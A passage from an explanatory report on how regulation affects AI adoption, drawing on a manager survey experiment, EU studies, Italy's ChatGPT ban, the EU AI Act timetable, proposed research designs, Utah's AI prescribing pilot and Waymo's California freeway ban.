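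- Data privacy: a California law due to take effect in 2020.

The managers then estimated how many business processes their company would use AI in the following year, averaging 3.4. Reading about the general law lowered the answer by 0.55, or about 16 percent. The industry regulator's approach had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. The privacy law had a clear effect only after adjustments for differences between the managers.

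Reminding managers of existing law reduced their planned AI use slightly more than the general law did, although existing law had not changed. Apparently, they had not thought much about lawsuits before the reminder. Part of the general law's effect may also have come from making managers think about lawsuits. If so, the experiment overstates how much a new law would deter managers who already worry about liability.

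In retail, all four descriptions cut planned use by 23 to 28 percent. In health care, the general law and the reminder of existing law reduced it. In transport, none of the descriptions had a significant effect. Lee and colleagues link this to the road safety regulator's light approach, and the description of that agency did present it as removing barriers and issuing voluntary guidance. But only about 230 managers worked in transport, fewer than 50 per description, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

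The general law did not significantly change how much managers planned to spend on AI. It moved about 3 percentage points of the AI budget, mostly from staff training and software purchases, into developing a strategy, which took about 15 percent on average. A company that spends the same money on 16 percent fewer processes pays about 19 percent more for each, as one would expect if the law imposed a compliance cost. The budget figures are rough, though, because some managers may have answered in thousands of dollars. All four descriptions also made managers consider safety more important, so a rule could make AI safer while reducing its use.

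The fall in planned use came mainly from firms with revenue below $10 million. Most of these firms would probably have been exempt, because the bill covered firms with annual revenue of at least $50 million or personal data on more than a million consumers. Under a real law, their managers would have had time to learn whether they were exempt.

The experiment was run when companies adopted AI by buying or building a system for a particular process. Employees can now open a chatbot without asking anyone, so a rule that makes managers hesitate may do less to slow AI use. The managers in the experiment also had to guess how customers would react. If they underestimated how much a law would reassure customers, the experiment overstates the loss.

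### Older market rules and AI use in Europe

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI use by firms in 24 industries and 15 EU countries between 2021 and 2025, and found less of it where regulation was heavier. None of the regulation they measured concerns the safety of AI. They used three kinds of older rule:

- Rules that limit competition in energy, transport, communications, business services and retail, weighted by how much each industry buys from those sectors.
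- Rules on digital markets, such as merger control and access to data, weighted by how digital each industry is.
- Job protection, meaning how hard it is to hire and fire people, weighted by each industry's usual staff turnover.

The scores for the first two date from 2018, three years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

Stricter job protection had the most consistent link with lower AI use, and Cette and colleagues suggest that it makes firms slower to reorganise their staff around the technology. Rules limiting competition among suppliers had a weaker link. When an industry's burden from these rules was one standard deviation heavier, the share of firms using at least three kinds of AI was about 8 percent of a standard deviation lower, and the link was not significant in the 2025 data alone. Neither kind of rule was significantly related to the share of firms using no AI.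 The digital market rules were significantly related to that share, but countries' scores differed so little in 2018 that a few unusual countries could have produced the result.

Cette and colleagues used rules from before 2021, which makes it less likely that AI use caused the rules, but they say reverse causation is still possible. Their results don't test whether regulation increases adoption by building trust, because a rule that shields an electricity company from competition doesn't give people a reason to trust AI. The results are more relevant to comparisons between Europe and the US, since some of the European lag that critics blame on the AI Act may come from older rules on hiring and competition.

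The study also covers firms' reasons for not using AI. Between 2021 and 2024, extensive use was lower in industries where more firms mentioned legal, ethical or privacy concerns. In 2025 that link disappeared, even though the share of firms mentioning legal uncertainty had kept rising. Extensive use was instead lower where more firms lacked skills, suitable data or compatible systems. Cette and colleagues think that firms worry first about the law and later about whether they can make the technology work, and that the AI Act could still reduce their hesitation. If they are right, the law is becoming clearer after it has stopped being the main obstacle. However, each of the two comparisons has only 350 observations, and firms that give one reason tend to give the others too.

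### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company's chatbot became unavailable there. The authority accepted OpenAI's changes on 28 April, after the company added a privacy notice and let Europeans opt out of having their data used for training, according to *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025). The order enforced privacy law against one product and set no safety standard for AI. It closed a market that had been open, the reverse of regulation that opens a market by permitting a product.

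Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT made a good natural experiment. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares software developers in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. It uses the public work of more than 36,000 people on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Overall, the ban had no significant effect on how much Italian developers produced. Less experienced Italian developers became about 10 percent more likely to post work in the first two working days, perhaps because they had been losing time on the chatbot's mistakes, but the effect then shrank.

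In an earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky studied about 8,000 professional developers and instead reported that output halved for two business days. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7 percent. Whether researchers find an effect on programmers, and how large it is, therefore depends on whom they include and how they measure output.

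None of those figures measures how many people stopped using AI. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, and use of the anonymity network Tor both jumped, so many Italians evidently looked for a way round the ban. GitHub's coding assistant also remained available. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, come closer to measuring use. They checked financial analysts' reports with software that detects AI-written text, and found that Italian analysts used less AI during the ban. The Italians also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Analysts may show a clearer response than programmers because many employers forbid the tools that people use to get round such bans, while some programmers work at home on their own projects.

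The ban therefore reduced AI use in at least one profession, as expected when a regulator removes the most popular product. A better test of trust would be whether Italians used ChatGPT more after it returned with stronger privacy terms than they would have without the ban or the new terms. The GitHub study can't show this because it ends on 6 April, three weeks before the service came back.

### Why the EU AI Act is not yet a test

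The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but its duties start on different dates, listed in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and a duty to make staff competent in using AI |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of the duties already in place |
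| December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The last two rows matter most for trust because they cover the uses in which people find it hardest to judge quality for themselves. Stand-alone high-risk systems include AI used in hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review, and the regulated products include medical devices and machinery. The stand-alone duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the Council of the EU gave final approval in June 2026 to an amendment that delayed them, according to its *Timeline*.

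The European Commission had asked for more time because two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their August 2025 deadline for the technical standards. The standards are voluntary, but the Commission calls them "decisive for legal certainty", since they set out what companies should do and what officials should check. Without them, companies could have faced compliance costs under the high-risk rules but gained little of the clarity that the permission channel requires.

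The Act applies to all EU countries on the same dates, so it can't explain why some use more AI than others. In 2025, 42 percent of firms in Denmark used AI, compared with 5.2 percent in Romania, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Denmark's share had risen by 14.5 points in a year. Skills explain some of the gap between countries, since Cette and colleagues found that training and technical expertise were among the strongest predictors of AI use. Firm size matters too, as the German figures showed, so a country with many small firms will tend to use less AI whatever its laws.

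Countries outside the EU are an imperfect comparison group because they don't all have the same products. ChatGPT was unavailable in China and Russia, among other countries, when Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote. The US had the leading models, but it also has larger firms and looser hiring rules than the EU.

Comparing AI adoption before and after enforcement of the Act began could mislead badly if the figures came from two different surveys. In October 2026, two months after enforcement began, The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reported a Commission survey in which 42 percent of small and mid-sized firms used AI or algorithmic management, about twice the share Eurostat reported for 2025. But the Commission surveyed different firms and counted software that schedules or monitors staff, which doesn't always involve AI.

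### How researchers could test an AI safety law

US states offer better comparisons because they pass AI rules at different times, and some pass none. The country has no comprehensive federal AI law, and states supply many of the binding rules for particular uses, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026).

In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) applied this design to election laws. Between 2019 and 2025, 26 states banned deceptive AI content in elections or required campaigns to label it. The researchers collected websites, emails and posts on X from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates and used detection software to estimate how much of this content was AI-generated.

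Gueorguieva and colleagues first found 6 percent more AI content where a labelling law applied and 15 percent more where a ban did. When they compared candidates in the same state before and after its law, and allowed for the national trend, the difference across all offices fell to about zero. The initial difference may have arisen because legislators acted where campaigns were already using more AI. Candidates for federal office did use slightly less AI under a state law, but Gueorguieva and colleagues say this doesn't show that the laws caused the difference. They also used the two-way regression whose weakness Goodman-Bacon showed.

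The laws target deception rather than ordinary campaign writing, so there was little reason to expect a large effect. They may also have had little force. The researchers found no label on any of the 505 X posts whose images the software attributed to AI. We can't learn what an enforced law would do by studying one that campaigns ignore, so a future study should record inspections and penalties as well as the date each law took effect.

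Detection software can miss AI use. Of the 129 candidates whose accounts showed spending on AI tools, 48 percent had no detectable AI content. Many of the tools help with phone calls and logistics, which leave no trace in published posts. Records of payments or of activity inside the tools would measure AI use better than a detector or a yes-or-no survey.

A stronger design would also include a use of AI that the law doesn't cover. Suppose, for example, that some states require an audit before employers use AI to screen job applicants but don't regulate AI in marketing.

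| Share of firms using AI | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, states with the law | 20% | 28% | +8 |
| Hiring, states without it | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| Marketing, states with the law | 30% | 42% | +12 |
| Marketing, states without it | 30% | 38% | +8 |

A before-and-after comparison suggests that the law added 8 points to AI use in hiring. Comparing states with and without the law gives a loss of 2 points. But AI use in marketing also grew 4 points more in the states with the law, probably for reasons unrelated to audits. Subtracting that difference gives an effect of minus 6 points. Calomiris and Jaremski used the same kind of three-way comparison for insured banks. The estimate would be too low if the law led firms to move money from AI in hiring to AI in marketing, so a researcher should also check whether total use changed.

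New AI models usually reach every US state on the same day, so most of their effect cancels out in a comparison of states with and without the law. Some of it remains, because a model that is good at programming will do more for a state with many software firms. Besides taking the usual precautions for staggered laws, the researcher would need to survey job applicants and managers in both groups of states about their trust in AI, before and after the law takes effect. If use rises but trust doesn't, the law probably worked by making managers less afraid of lawsuits.

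The EU's timetable allows a narrower test. Between December 2027 and August 2028, high-risk duties will apply to AI used in hiring or credit but not to AI in machinery or medical devices, so researchers could compare adoption between the two groups within each country. The result would be rough because the window is only eight months, firms know both dates in advance, and machinery and medical devices already have their own safety rules.

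The other test could start now, because the delay changed what firms expected. Until the EU agreed to postpone the duties in 2026, employers had reason to think their hiring systems would soon need to comply. If AI use in hiring rose faster than in marketing after the postponement, fear of compliance costs had probably been holding it back. If it slowed, firms may have been waiting for the clarity the rules would bring.

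### When a regulator decides who may operate

In some markets, companies need official approval before they can sell an AI service. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes one example. Utah lets Nolla Health's AI system prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

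This is the permission channel, and the stages reduce the compliance cost as evidence builds up. If each review costs a hypothetical $20, reviews for the first 500 patients cost the company $10,000. If a doctor later checks one prescription in twenty, the cost falls to $1 a patient. As in Carpenter's model of drug approval, the company has to produce evidence to sell.

Sign-ups will measure how many patients accept an AI prescriber that doctors supervise, but not how many would have accepted an unsupervised one, because the state doesn't offer that option. Nor will they measure how many of these patients would otherwise have gone to a doctor for the same cream.

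Driverless taxis have been operating in California for longer. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that Waymo, a sister company of Google, gives more than half a million rides a week across its markets. The company found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. As with the airlines after 1938, growth alongside a good safety record is consistent with the trust channel but doesn't prove it. It also doesn't show how much of the passengers' trust comes from the regulator and how much from uneventful trips.

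California's freeway ban on Waymo shows more clearly how adoption can depend on regulators' permission. On 11 November 2026 the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt. The order stopped its driverless freeway trips in the state, regardless of passenger demand. Waymo then paused these trips nationwide, so other states can't be used to estimate how many trips California would have had without the order.

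Trips on city streets continued and are a better test of trust. If passengers took the ban as a sign that the cars are dangerous, street trips should fall in California compared with cities where the news got less attention. If they trust the regulator to stop only what is unsafe, street trips should hold up, as air travel did after the DC-10 was grounded. The comparison would have to account for passengers who switched from freeways to slower street routes, and for Waymo's two safety recalls later that month.
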